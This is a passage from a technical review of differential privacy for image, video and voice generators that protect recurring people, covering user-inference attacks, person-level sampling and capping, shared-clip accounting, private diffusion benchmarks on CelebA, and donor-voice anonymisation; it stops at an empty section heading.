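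Users are also easier to detect when their documents share a short phrase. In CC News, a five-token phrase shared by all of a user's documents raised the detection AUC from 63% to 69%. In Reddit, a ten-token phrase raised it from 56% to 65%. A recurring studio backdrop or sign-off line might also make a person easier to detect in footage.

Several common precautions gave little protection. Clipping gradients without adding noise had no effect, because the artificial users' gradients were no larger than other users'. Stopping early did not help much, since the attack on CC News reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of training. Deleting duplicate articles lowered the AUC on CC News from 65.7% to 59.1%, but the attack on Enron succeeded without any duplicates. A model ten times larger was no more vulnerable.

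### What record-level privacy does to user inference

Kandpal and colleagues then trained on the Enron emails with a DP guarantee for each email, at a delta of one in a million. This is equivalent to a guarantee for each clip of the newsreader.

| Epsilon per email | Loss on unseen text | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.77 | 64.7% | 11.8% | 8.8% |
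| 8 | 2.71 | 66.7% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| 32 | 2.67 | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| No DP | 2.43 | 88.1% | 27.9% | 4.4% |

Record-level DP removed more than half of the attack's advantage over guessing, but the attack still beat guessing even at an epsilon of 2. The group privacy bound allows this. An epsilon of 2 corresponds to a μ of roughly 0.45 for one email and about 125 for a sender with 279 emails, which sets no useful limit. The real attack did far worse than the bound allows, so the bound greatly overstates the danger in this case, at least from this attack.

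The apparent evidence in the last column that DP made detection easier rests on only a few people. All the percentages in the last two columns are multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had 68 participants. If so, the rise from 4.4% to 8.8% is a rise from three people to six. If the group of absent senders was equally small, a 1% false-positive rate allowed no false positives, and one unusual sender could change the result.

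It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from privacy. Relaxing epsilon from 2 to 32 hardly changed the AUC, and all three private models predicted text much worse than the ordinary one. Ordinary training reached a lower loss than the best private model after a third of one pass through the data. The private models may have learned less about each sender because they learned less about email in general. The early-stopping result is evidence against this explanation, since on CC News a briefly trained model was already almost as vulnerable as a fully trained one. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a private model with an ordinary one of equal quality.

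### The missing test for image and video generators

Later membership tests for image generators start from the suspect picture. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, measure whether a model's prediction for an image would improve if it moved towards the prediction for a different caption. Training images leave less room for improvement. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes a test for closed systems that alters a picture and its text and observes how the model removes the noise. Its benchmark draws members and non-members from the same distribution, which avoids the main flaw in the video experiments of Wang and colleagues. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) presents a method for testing a single image or a whole set. The set could be one person's photographs,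 but the method tests only whether a developer used those photographs, not others of the same person.

Earlier research tested for people in other kinds of model. Kandpal and colleagues cite attacks on speech recognition in internet-connected devices and on face recognition, but neither kind of system generates footage.

None of these studies attacks an image or video generator trained with record-level DP to find out whether a person was in its data, though such a test may exist elsewhere. The closest is the Enron experiment, which used text, a small model and 136 people. It is therefore an open question how much a clip-level guarantee protects a recurring face in practice. The proof sets no useful limit, and the defence of the emails was partly successful.

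An experiment that avoids the weaknesses of the existing ones has not yet been run. It would leave some people out of training entirely and hold back a few clips of everyone for the attacker. Several hundred absent people would be enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1%, and the detection rate at that level would also give a lower bound on the person-level epsilon. The number of training clips per person should vary from one to 1,000, because theory predicts that protection fades within the first dozen.

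The absent people should also be missing from the training data of any public model that the developer starts from, which rules out most celebrities. Kandpal and colleagues had the same problem because GPT-Neo's original training data overlapped with their collections. They argue that this made participants harder to tell from outsiders, so their results probably understate the risk.

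## Training with the person as the protected unit

A developer can limit the combined contribution of all of a person's clips instead of relying on a clip-level guarantee for a recurring face. The simplest methods assume that every clip shows one person and is labeled correctly.

### Capping each person's clips

The least disruptive method keeps ordinary DP-SGD and trims the data first. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, developed it for text, but its steps apply equally to video:

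1. Choose a contribution bound b, the largest number of clips that one person may supply.
2. Keep b clips, picked at random, from everyone who has more than b, and all the clips of everyone else.
3. Run DP-SGD on what remains, sampling and clipping each clip separately.
4. Calculate epsilon for a group of b clips instead of for one clip.

The last step uses the exact group accounting described earlier. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that developers who relied on the general group privacy rule added orders of magnitude more noise than they needed.

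Ponomareva and colleagues note that the established libraries for private training provide only record-level guarantees. A developer who first caps the number of records per person can use these libraries unchanged and adjust only the calculation of epsilon.

Training discards clips of people above the cap, and it adds enough noise to hide a person at the cap, which is more than people below it need. A cap of 1,000 would keep all of the newsreader's clips, but the noise would then have to hide all of them at once. Charles and colleagues tried many caps on posts by Stack Overflow users and on news articles grouped by website. The best cap was close to the median number of records per user, about 128 for Stack Overflow and 16 for the news sites. Because the median is computed from private data, they suggest estimating it with a differentially private algorithm.

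The developer must also decide which clips to keep. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares several selection rules for text. For video, it makes sense to choose clips from different source videos, so that ten nearly identical shots from one interview do not fill the cap. The rule can depend on a person's own clips but not on anyone else's, because otherwise removing one person would change which clips the developer keeps for others.

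### Sampling people instead of clips

The alternative is to combine each person's clips into a single gradient at every training step. It comes from federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model and each sends back one update. In a data centre, a step works as follows:

1. Include each person with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. For each person included, draw up to G of their clips at random, compute the gradients and average them.
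3. If the average is longer than the clipping norm C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the results for all the people, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and adjust the model.

If the newsreader drops out of a batch, the sum loses one vector of length at most C, whether she has one clip in the dataset or 1,000. The standard accounting for a single record therefore applies with people in place of records, and the guarantee does not depend on how many clips anyone has. Dockhorn and colleagues used the same reasoning when they averaged the loss over 32 noisy copies of an image.

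The developer doesn't need to discard any clips beforehand, because each time the newsreader enters a batch, the developer can draw different ones. Averaging the clips' gradients can also reduce the noise, because the average of G unrelated gradients is only about 1/√G as long as a single one, which lets the developer lower the clipping norm. Clips of one person at one desk have similar gradients, so averaging them reduces the noise less than averaging varied footage does.

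Charles and colleagues conjecture that sampling people loses its noise advantage over sampling individual records when all of a person's gradients point the same way and both methods use all of that person's records. They proved a weaker version of this.

Theory also suggests that adding clips of the same people helps less than adding new people. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) showed that having m examples from each person reduces the number of people needed for privacy by a factor of roughly √m. Ten clips per person would therefore help about as much as having three times as many people. The paper's general construction is far too slow for training a large model, so the result mainly shows how much a developer can hope to gain.

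In the Stack Overflow experiments, too, the best use of extra computing power at an epsilon of 4 was to sample more people with one example each, up to 512 people per batch, and only then to take more examples from each person. For larger computing budgets, Charles and colleagues estimate whether doubling the number of people or the number of examples per person would reduce the noise more, double that number, and repeat until the budget runs out.

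In experiments, person sampling usually produced better language models than capping, but it takes more engineering. The data pipeline has to carry identity labels into training, form batches by person and clip gradients by person. Ponomareva and colleagues found no well-known library that offers this ready-made.

### A precedent in video

*Differentially Private Video Activity Recognition* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) takes nearly this approach, but protects each source video instead of each person. The model trains on short clips. At each step, the method, called Multi-Clip DP-SGD, samples videos, takes several clips from each, averages each video's gradients, clips that average and adds noise.

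The guarantee is video-level, so the newsreader's 50 videos would count as 50 units. Replacing the video label with a person label in the sampling step would make it sample by person.

The models classified the action in a video. The researchers adapted a model pre-trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of action videos, to UCF-101, which has 13,320 videos. At an epsilon of 5 and a delta of one in 100,000, accuracy reached 80.9% with eight clips per video, 6.7 percentage points higher than with one clip. On HMDB-51, a set of 6,849 videos, using eight clips instead of one raised accuracy from 51.7% to 57.5%.

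The paper reports a larger gain of 76 points on UCF-101, but this is over a model trained privately from scratch, which reached only 4.9%. Most of the gain comes from pre-training, since adapting only the last layer of the pre-trained model, with one clip per video, gave 75%. The privacy guarantee does not cover the people in Kinetics-400, the pre-training dataset.

The privacy proof also holds for generators, because it depends only on the length of the clipped average and not on the model's task. The accuracy figures don't indicate how well a generator would perform, since adapting a few layers to name an action is much easier than learning to generate video.

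### Capping and person sampling on the toy dataset

The toy dataset has a million clips of 100,000 people. A batch of 10,000 clips includes each clip with a probability of 1%, while a batch of 10,000 people includes each person with a probability of 10%. Random sampling therefore hides a person less well than a clip. Ghazi and colleagues give a standard formula for the effect. If a step has an epsilon of ε for a unit that always takes part, then for a unit that takes part with probability η the epsilon is

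ε′ = ln(1 + η · (e^ε − 1))

A step with an epsilon of 1 drops to 0.017 at a sampling rate of 1%, but only to 0.16 at 10%.

A simple approximation gives the effect over a whole run. With many steps and plenty of noise, the total μ for a unit is close to

μ ≈ s · √T / σ

where T is the number of steps, σ is the noise multiplier and s is the average number of clipped gradients that the unit adds to a batch. Consider a run of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 4. For one clip, μ is 0.01 × 100 / 4 = 0.25, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1 at a delta of one in a million. The table shows the noise multiplier that gives the same μ when the guarantee protects a person.

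| Method | Unit protected | Newsreader's clips available for training | Average gradients per batch from the unit | Noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling clips, no cap | One clip | 1,000 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Sampling clips, no cap | The newsreader | 1,000 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Sampling clips, cap of 10 | Any person | 10 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Sampling people | Any person | 1,000 | 0.1 | 40 |

The third row covers the case where the cap removes half the dataset, including 990 of the newsreader's clips. Each remaining clip then has a 2% chance of being in a batch of 10,000, so a person with ten clips adds an average of 0.2 gradients to each batch.

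Capping each person at one clip would lower the noise multiplier to 40, the same as for person sampling, but would leave only 100,000 clips for the entire run. Person sampling with one clip per person computes the same number of gradients per step and can still use all one million clips.

With either person sampling or the cap of ten, the developer needs at least ten times as much noise as for a clip-level guarantee with the same epsilon. Accepting a weaker guarantee reduces the noise considerably. At an epsilon of 8, person sampling needs a noise multiplier of about 6.5 and the cap of ten needs about 13. Training on more people also reduces the noise needed. With a million people instead of 100,000, each person would have a 1% chance of being in a batch of 10,000, and the noise multiplier for an epsilon of 1.1 would fall back to 4.

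Person sampling also changes the mix of training data. A passer-by's only clip enters about 1,000 of the 10,000 batches. The newsreader enters equally often, but only one of her clips is drawn each time, so any particular clip appears about once. People with few clips therefore make up a much larger share of the training examples than of the original footage.

### Giving each clip its own budget

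Under the cap of ten, the passer-by adds only 0.02 gradients to an average batch, a tenth as many as a person at the cap. That gives the passer-by a μ of 0.025, much stronger protection than the developer promised. Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues, in *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, treat this as waste. They set one target for every person and divide it among that person's records, so that a record from someone with many records gets a smaller share. They propose two ways of doing so:

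- In the sampling version, records from people with many records enter batches less often, and records from people with few enter more often. The average batch size stays the same.
- In the clipping version, all records enter batches equally often, but the clipping norm for each record is inversely proportional to the number of records its owner has.

In the toy dataset, the sampling version would include the passer-by's clip in a batch with probability 10%, each clip of a ten-clip person with probability 1%, and each of the newsreader's clips with probability 0.01%. Each person would then contribute an average of 0.1 gradients per batch, and the approximation above would again give a noise multiplier of 40.

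The clipping version would include each clip with 1% probability but limit each of the newsreader's gradients to a thousandth of C. Each person's average contribution would be at most 0.01C, and a noise multiplier of 4 would be enough. The contributions and the noise are both a tenth as large as in the sampling version, so their ratio is the same.

Kaiser and colleagues tested the idea on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with one to 92 X-rays each. They trained a classifier to recognise five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of one in 100,000 for each patient. To meet that guarantee for a patient with 92 X-rays, the general group rule sets epsilon at about 0.087 per X-ray and divides delta by roughly 270,000.

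They compared both versions against ordinary training, record-level DP and a plain cap that gives every record the same share of the budget. They tried caps from one to 64 records per patient and averaged the results of five training runs. Under the plain cap, accuracy fell as the cap rose, because most patients used only a fraction of their budget. Both versions with individual budgets performed about as well as record-level DP, whatever the cap, and did not differ substantially from each other.

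This is encouraging for data in which a few people have many records, but the comparison favours the new method. The budgets rest on the general group rule, which gives a far looser privacy bound at high caps than the exact accounting of Charles and colleagues. A plain cap with exact accounting would have been a stronger baseline, and the researchers did not test person sampling. The patient with the most X-rays had less than a tenth as many records as the newsreader. For differences that large, the researchers suggest combining individual budgets with a cap, since the model may learn little when a budget is split into very small parts.

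They also considered tracking each person's privacy loss during training and dropping that person's records once the budget ran out, but rejected this because models often forget data removed partway through training.

### Clips that show several people

Sampling by person fails if people share videos. An interview would count toward both the host's average gradient and the guest's, so changing the host's footage would also change every guest's clipped gradient. The noise is only large enough to hide a change in one person's gradient.

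In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) propose a definition of privacy for such data, called fixed-graph differential privacy. They represent the dataset as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of people. Each training example is a link joining everyone whose information it may contain. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same network and differ only in the content of examples that involve one particular person. This definition would let a developer tell the newsreader that the model would be nearly the same if every clip showing her had contained different footage.

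The definition treats the network as fixed, so it does not hide how often the newsreader appears or with whom. A stronger definition, in which the person is added or removed entirely, is much harder to satisfy. Removing the newsreader frees space under the caps of everyone who appeared with her, which lets in other clips, and those may push out still others. Ganesh and colleagues know of only fragile, contrived cases in which their method would violate the stronger definition. They leave open whether a realistic attack exists.

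For video, the more serious problem is that building the network often requires face recognition, whereas emails list their senders and recipients. If the labels come from the pictures, changing the newsreader's footage also changes the network, and the definition no longer describes what happens. The researchers acknowledge that identifying faces is difficult and suggest making further assumptions or assigning each example to one person. Labels from cast lists or programme schedules would fit the definition better because they do not depend on the pictures.

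Once the network exists, the developer selects clips so that nobody appears in more than b of them, then trains with DP-SGD and group accounting. Finding the largest selection is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Ganesh and colleagues use a greedy method that sorts the examples from fewest people to most and goes through the list once, keeping an example if everyone in it appears in fewer than b of those already kept.

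They tested the method on abstracts of scientific papers, treating each paper's authors as the people in the example. With a cap of three abstracts per author, it kept 475,831 abstracts, close to the maximum possible of 482,128, but the cap excluded most of the 1.7 million abstracts in the training set. The greedy method also favours examples with few people, and a random selection of the same size trained a better model. In video, this bias would favour people talking alone over interviews and crowds.

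The greedy method has to process examples one after another, which is slow for very large datasets. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, describe a version that many machines can run together. It works in rounds:

1. All clips get a random ranking that is the same for everyone.
2. Each person with space left nominates their highest-ranked available clips, up to the number they can still supply.
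3. The software selects a clip only if everyone in it has nominated it.
4. When a person reaches the cap, the software removes their remaining clips from the pool, and the next round begins.

They present the algorithm without experiments, so it is unclear how many clips it would keep in practice compared with the greedy method.

A case with four clips and a cap of one clip per person shows how the methods differ:

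| Clip | People shown | Greedy method | Method in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newsreader, reporter | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | Reporter, minister | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3 | Minister, farmer | Dropped | Kept |
| 4 | Farmer | Kept | Dropped |

The greedy method starts with clip 4 because it shows only one person, the farmer, who then reaches the cap. Next it keeps clip 1, so the newsreader and the reporter also reach the cap. It drops clip 2 because the reporter would appear a second time, and clip 3 because the farmer would. The minister does not appear in the training data.

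For the method in rounds, suppose the random ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4. In the first round, the newsreader and the reporter both nominate clip 1, the minister nominates clip 2 and the farmer nominates clip 3. Only clip 1 is nominated by everyone who appears in it, so the software selects it and removes clip 2, which also shows the reporter. In the second round, the minister and the farmer both nominate clip 3. The software selects it and removes clip 4, leaving everyone with exactly one clip. This result depends on the ranking. With the ranking 2, 3, 1, 4, the method would have kept clips 2 and 4 and left out the newsreader.

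In both selections, each person appears in at most one clip, so a clip-level guarantee is also a guarantee for each person's content. If the main speakers were the newsreader, the reporter, the minister and the farmer, in that order, a developer who assigned each clip only to its main speaker could keep all four clips without seeming to exceed the cap. The reporter, the minister and the farmer would each appear in two clips, however, so their μ would be twice the stated value.

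### How implementations go wrong

The linking errors described earlier also weaken person sampling. If the newsreader has five labels in the toy run, each enters 10% of batches independently, so she adds an average of 0.5 gradients per batch instead of 0.1. Her μ rises from 0.25 to 1.25, and her epsilon from about 1.1 to about 6.3. If the developer suspects that one person may have up to five labels, they can account for groups of five from the start, but keeping epsilon at 1.1 would take five times as much noise.

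Developers may also leave earlier stages of training out of the privacy calculation. If the newsreader's clips help train two successive versions of a generator, each with a μ of 0.25, the total μ is about 0.35 and the epsilon about 1.5. Many generators also use a network that compresses pictures, which developers can easily overlook. If a developer trained it on the same footage without noise, the guarantee does not cover the finished system.

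Charles and colleagues show one way to keep fine-tuning data out of pre-training. They deleted from the pre-training data all near-duplicates of their fine-tuning texts and everything from the same websites. They did this to measure the benefit of private training fairly, but a developer could do the same to protect privacy. For a recurring person, the developer would also have to delete any other footage of the same face from that data.

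Another common shortcut is to treat the number of clips per person as public. Kaiser and colleagues do this and consider the risk acceptable in most cases. The risk is probably acceptable for a newsreader, but 92 X-rays of one person suggest a long illness, and a count of clips from a hospital or a police station could be just as revealing. The shortcut also affects the proof, because if the software sets everyone's sampling rate to reach a fixed batch size, removing one person changes the rates of all the others.

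A developer can avoid this by fixing the rule in advance. In the toy dataset, if each person's clips are sampled at a rate of 10% divided by that person's number of clips, removing the newsreader doesn't change anyone else's rate. Sampling people with a fixed probability has the same advantage. A cap also needs a fixed sampling rate, since a rate calculated from the number of remaining clips reveals a little about that number.

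Errors that affect all private training can also undermine a person-level guarantee. One error is to shuffle the data, as Abadi and colleagues did, but calculate epsilon as if the data had been sampled independently. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true epsilon can be up to four times the calculated one, and they know of only one library, Opacus, that samples correctly. Charles and colleagues also shuffled their data, but they warn against reporting guarantees for sensitive data on that basis. For the news articles, they also calculated epsilon as if there were ten times as many websites as the data contained. Researchers can still compare methods this way, but a developer who copied the settings would get a weaker guarantee than the calculated one.

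If independent sampling is impractical, a developer can use correlated noise, in which later steps cancel part of the noise from earlier ones. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain the theory and note that it supported the first production neural network trained on user data with a published DP guarantee. In the version that Ganesh and colleagues tested, the developer keeps each person's clips at least a set number of batches apart and limits how many times the person takes part, so the batches don't need to be random. The μ for the run grows with the square root of the number of times a person takes part, so taking part ten times gives a μ about three times as large as taking part once.

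Some parts of a neural network mix information from different people before gradient clipping. Batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the average of its batch, lets one person's clips change everyone else's gradients. So do some methods for balancing work between the parts of a large model. Software that averages gradients over small groups for speed can cause a related problem if a group contains clips of several people. Changing one person's clips could then reverse the group's clipped gradient, a shift of up to 2C instead of C, where C is the clipping limit. The developer has to group the clips by person before averaging, or double the noise.

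## Measuring the loss of quality

Protecting a person takes more noise than protecting a clip, and noise makes pictures worse. Most published measurements cover only guarantees for a single image, and even those guarantees reduce quality considerably. CelebA, the usual test set for faces, has about 20 photographs per person, so it allows a rough estimate of how much further protecting each person would reduce quality.

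### Making private diffusion training work

Most earlier private image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. This training is unstable, and the noise in DP-SGD can make it more so. Dockhorn and colleagues switched to diffusion models, which train on one simple loss. On a toy dataset, they also confirmed that each denoising step was a simpler function to learn than a GAN's single step from noise to picture.

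Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so a private run has fewer steps than an ordinary one and needs to learn more from each. This is why the loss was averaged over up to 32 noisy copies of each image. On handwritten digits, the FID had almost levelled off by 16 copies, so going beyond 32 would have helped little.

The choice of noise levels in diffusion training also affected quality. A diffusion model learns the overall layout of a picture from heavily noised examples and the details from lightly noised ones. At an epsilon of 0.2, four standard recipes for choosing the levels gave FIDs from 98 to 197 on the digits. The best recipe put a lot of weight on heavy noise, probably because a model trained with such a small privacy budget can learn little beyond the layout.

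Their face generator also had only 1.8 million parameters, while the best ordinary generator for CIFAR-10 at the time had more than 100 million. On CelebA pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, its FID was 21.1 at an epsilon of 10, compared with 189.5 and 274.0 for two earlier private methods. At an epsilon of 1, its FID was 71.8.

### Faces at thumbnail size

Later methods give the network an easier start. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*, present FETA-Pro, which uses no public images and trains in three stages:

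1. Average random batches of private images, add noise to each average, and train the diffusion model on the resulting blurs. For CelebA there are 500 of them.
2. Summarise each private image as 10,000 numbers that capture texture and edges, average these over the whole dataset, and add noise once. Train a small one-step generator until its pictures have the same averages, then train the diffusion model on 60,000 of its pictures.
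3. Continue with DP-SGD on the private images themselves.

The first two stages are cheap in privacy because an average over thousands of images depends little on any one of them.

The table gives results for CelebA at 32 by 32 pixels. To measure accuracy, the researchers train a classifier on generated faces to tell men from women, then test it on real photographs. All the diffusion networks have 3.8 million parameters. The figures for public pretraining at an epsilon of 10 come from the DPImageBench comparison by Gong and colleagues.

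| Method | FID at epsilon 1 | Accuracy at epsilon 1 | FID at epsilon 10 | Accuracy at epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM, the method of Dockhorn and colleagues | 153.9 | 74.5% | 28.8 | 91.8% |
| DP-FETA, which starts from blurs only | 60.2 | 82.3% | 24.8 | 94.2% |
| FETA-Pro | 48.0 | 90.0% | 20.0 | 95.2% |
| PDP-Diffusion, pretrained on public images | 17.2 | 89.4% | 8.1 | 94.0% |
| PrivImage, pretrained on selected public images | 12.3 | 90.8% | 11.3 | 92.0% |

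Without noise, FETA-Pro reaches an FID of 7.0 and an accuracy of 95.3%. Compared with this, privacy at an epsilon of 10 barely lowers accuracy but nearly triples the FID. Telling men from women requires only coarse features that many thousands of pictures share, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the faces look right.

Results also vary between studies, so it is safer to compare them within one table than across papers. Dockhorn and colleagues reported an FID of 71.8 for their method at an epsilon of 1, less than half the figure in the table. The later tests used a different network and delta, and required the model to generate faces of a given gender. FETA-Pro's FID on handwritten digits ranged from 8.0 to 31.1, depending on how the researchers divided the privacy budget among the three stages.

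FID also hides a loss of variety. Gong and colleagues measured recall, the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones. At an epsilon of 10, recall on CelebA was 0.15 for DPDM and 0.17 for DP-FETA, compared with 0.61 for PDP-Diffusion. DPDM and DP-FETA, which were trained only on private faces, therefore missed most of the range of real faces.

The images in these tests are smaller than most phone icons. The same comparison includes larger CelebA images at an epsilon of 10, scored by FID. Private Evolution, in the last row, generates images with an already trained public model, matches each private image to the generated image it most resembles, adds noise to the match counts, and generates variations on the images with the highest noisy counts. It does not train on the private images.

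| Method | 32 × 32 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 28.8 | 106.7 | 210.8 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 8.1 | 91.7 | 121.1 |
| PrivImage | 11.3 | 23.6 | 106.3 |
| Private Evolution | 22.0 | 26.8 | 59.4 |

At 128 by 128 pixels, the classifier trained on PrivImage's faces was 61% accurate. Several of the weakest methods in the comparison also score about 61%, which is probably the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. Private Evolution handles larger pictures best because its public model can already generate them. The researchers kept the network at 3.8 million parameters for most methods and acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

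Every epsilon in these tables applies to a single image, although the same people appear repeatedly in CelebA. FETA-Pro's delta for CelebA is about one in two million, so an epsilon of 1 corresponds to a μ of roughly 0.23 per image. For a person with 20 images, μ is about 4.6, and the best possible attacker could detect 99% of such people with 1% false positives. At an epsilon of 10, μ is about 1.8 for one image and 36 for 20 images. The good results in the right-hand columns therefore come with no useful guarantee for the average celebrity in the data.

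### What public images add, and whom they expose

Pretraining on public images gives the largest gain in these tests. PDP-Diffusion trains without privacy noise on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, and then continues with DP-SGD on the private images. PrivImage first measures, with privacy noise, which kinds of content the private images show, and pretrains only on the 5% of ImageNet that matches them best. On CelebA at an epsilon of 1, PrivImage's FID is about a quarter of FETA-Pro's.

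The gain from public pretraining depends on how closely the public images resemble the private ones. For CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 10, Gong and colleagues pretrained the same model on different parts of ImageNet and trained a classifier on its output. Accuracy was 70.1% after pretraining on all of ImageNet, 78.9% with the 5% that matched CIFAR-10, and 53.8% with a random 5%. Replacing ImageNet with Places365, which shows scenes instead of objects, lowered the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.3% to 42.3%.

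Pretraining can also reduce quality. Handwritten digits look little like ImageNet photographs, and at an epsilon of 1, FETA-Pro reached 97.3% accuracy on them, against 94.5% for the pretrained PDP-Diffusion and 94.0% for the pretrained PrivImage. The two approaches also combine poorly. Adding FETA-Pro's early stages to a pretrained PrivImage model worsened the FID on CelebA from 12.3 to 23.1.

The guarantee does not cover the people in the public images. Gong and colleagues treat ImageNet and Places365 as free of privacy concerns but exclude LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, because it raises such concerns. The FETA-Pro researchers avoid public data partly because of these concerns, citing the language model GPT-2, which memorised one man's phone number from public web pages.

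The conflict is sharpest for faces, because the public images that help most are other people's faces. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, treat CelebA as private and pretrain on FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs. They also store noisy versions of some public images. To generate a picture, their system takes the first few denoising steps, looks up the stored image that most resembles the result, and continues from there. This allows much smaller batches, of as few as 64 images. But the finished system needs the stored public images to generate each picture, so the people in them are more exposed than they would be by ordinary pretraining.

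A developer who reports only the private stage can show a low FID and a small epsilon even when much of the quality comes from data about people the epsilon does not cover.

### The added cost of protecting people

By the approximation in the last section, sampling people instead of images at the same batch size and epsilon multiplies the noise by the average number of images per person, which is about 20 for CelebA.

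A developer could accept a weaker guarantee instead. With a delta of one in 100,000, which suits a dataset of 10,177 people, an epsilon of 10 per person requires a little over twice as much noise as the run with an epsilon of 1 per image. That is about as much noise as an epsilon of 0.4 per image would require. On handwritten digits, the method of Dockhorn and colleagues had an FID of 5.0 at an epsilon of 10, 23.4 at 1 and 61.9 at 0.2. On CelebA its FID was 71.8 at an epsilon of 1, so it would probably generate even worse faces with a weak person-level guarantee. A pretrained model might lose less quality, since PrivImage's FID hardly changed between epsilons of 10 and 1.

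This estimate assumes that a person's extra pictures do not reduce the noise. Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, worked out how much they could reduce it. For n people with m records each and a model with d parameters, the error in their main setting shrinks roughly as

1/√(mn) + √d / (n · √m · ε)

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the error added by protecting privacy. Doubling the number of people halves the privacy error, while doubling the records per person cuts it by only 29%. It has also been proved that no algorithm can do much better across a wide range of settings. If a developer instead uses a record-level method with group privacy, the privacy error does not fall as the number of records per person grows.

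The loss is smaller because of averaging. If everyone's records are random draws from the same source, the average of a person's m records is close to the average for everyone, and the gap shrinks as 1/√m. An algorithm can privately find the small region where these averages cluster, then add noise in proportion to the size of that region instead of the whole range of possible values. The formula applies to convex problems, which are simpler than neural networks, but the same 1/√m rate provably holds for the training loss of some non-convex models.

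Faces do not fit the assumption of identical sources well. The average of the newsreader's 1,000 clips is close to what is typical of her, not of everybody. Suppose that 10% of the variance between clips comes from who is in them and the rest from pose, light and words. Averaging ten clips per person then reduces the spread between people's averages to 44% of the spread between single clips, compared with 32% if the sources were identical. With 1,000 clips per person, the spread is still 32%, compared with 3% for identical sources. The 10% is invented, but any fixed difference between people keeps the spread from falling to zero, and a generator has to learn those differences to draw varied faces.

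Levy and colleagues acknowledge that extra records bring no improvement when people's sources differ arbitrarily, though their guarantees hold when the sources differ slightly. They note that if people have different numbers of records, the median number replaces m. Most people in the toy dataset have fewer than ten clips, so the newsreader's hundreds of clips would add almost nothing to this kind of improvement. They also proved that with a fixed number of people the error cannot reach zero, even with unlimited records from each. This minimum error is negligible with thousands of people, but not in a collection built around one talk-show host.

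The experiments in the last section agree with the theory, since Charles and colleagues also gained more from adding people than from adding text per person. But those experiments measured how accurately models predicted text and labels, not the quality of generated faces.

Private Evolution would be unusually easy to adapt to protect people. If each person had one vote per round, however many pictures they had, noise scaled to a single vote would protect the person. On CelebA there would be about 10,000 votes instead of 200,000, so the noise would matter more. The method also depends on a public model that can already draw suitable faces. At 32 by 32 pixels and an epsilon of 10, its accuracy was 74.2%, well below that of the trained models.

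### Replacing voices before training

The newsreader is also recognisable by her voice. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alters recordings before they are released, so the guarantee does not depend on how anyone trains on them later. The system extracts a transcript and a voice embedding, randomly changes the embedding, and uses Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech model, to read the transcript in the changed voice. The guarantee is that any two speakers would be nearly equally likely to produce the released voice.

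They measured protection by the equal error rate of a voice-matching attacker, which is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. An attacker who guesses at random would score 50%.

Adding noise directly to the embedding worked badly. The noise has to cover the large range of values the embedding's 2,048 numbers could take, even though real voices occupy a small part of that range. The attacker's error rate stopped rising once epsilon fell to about 2,600, which is far too large for any meaningful guarantee. Near that point, an attacker who knew the method and had recordings of the same sentences still confirmed 20% to 30% of speakers with 1% false positives. The researchers suspect that the protection at smaller epsilons comes from broken speech, but this is hard to reconcile with their scores for intelligibility and naturalness, which barely changed at any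 epsilon.

Their better method gives each speaker the voice of a real donor, chosen at random from a pool of 527. The probability of choosing a donor is proportional to e^(εs/4), where s is the similarity between the speaker's voice and the donor's on a scale from −1 to 1. At an epsilon of 1, the most similar donor is at most 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the least similar. The attacker did no better than chance up to an epsilon of about 100, and the speech stayed clear and natural throughout. A developer can therefore choose a strong guarantee with little loss of sound quality, but the speech will no longer be in the speaker's own voice.

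As in training, the guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Choosing a new donor for each utterance gives an utterance-level guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, a speaker with 1,000 utterances, each at an epsilon of 1, then has a total epsilon of 1,000. Using one donor for all of a speaker's utterances keeps the total at 1, but it requires a speaker label from outside the audio, which is often missing for web video.

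Donors get no guarantee, and they become a new group of recurring people. If a developer assigned the 100,000 people in the toy dataset to 527 donors at random, each donor's voice would be in about 1,900 of the million clips, nearly twice as many as show the newsreader. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suggest using synthetic voices where the donor recordings' licence does not cover this use. Their method also leaves the words unchanged, so a catchphrase could still identify a speaker, and in video the face would too.

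### What makes video harder

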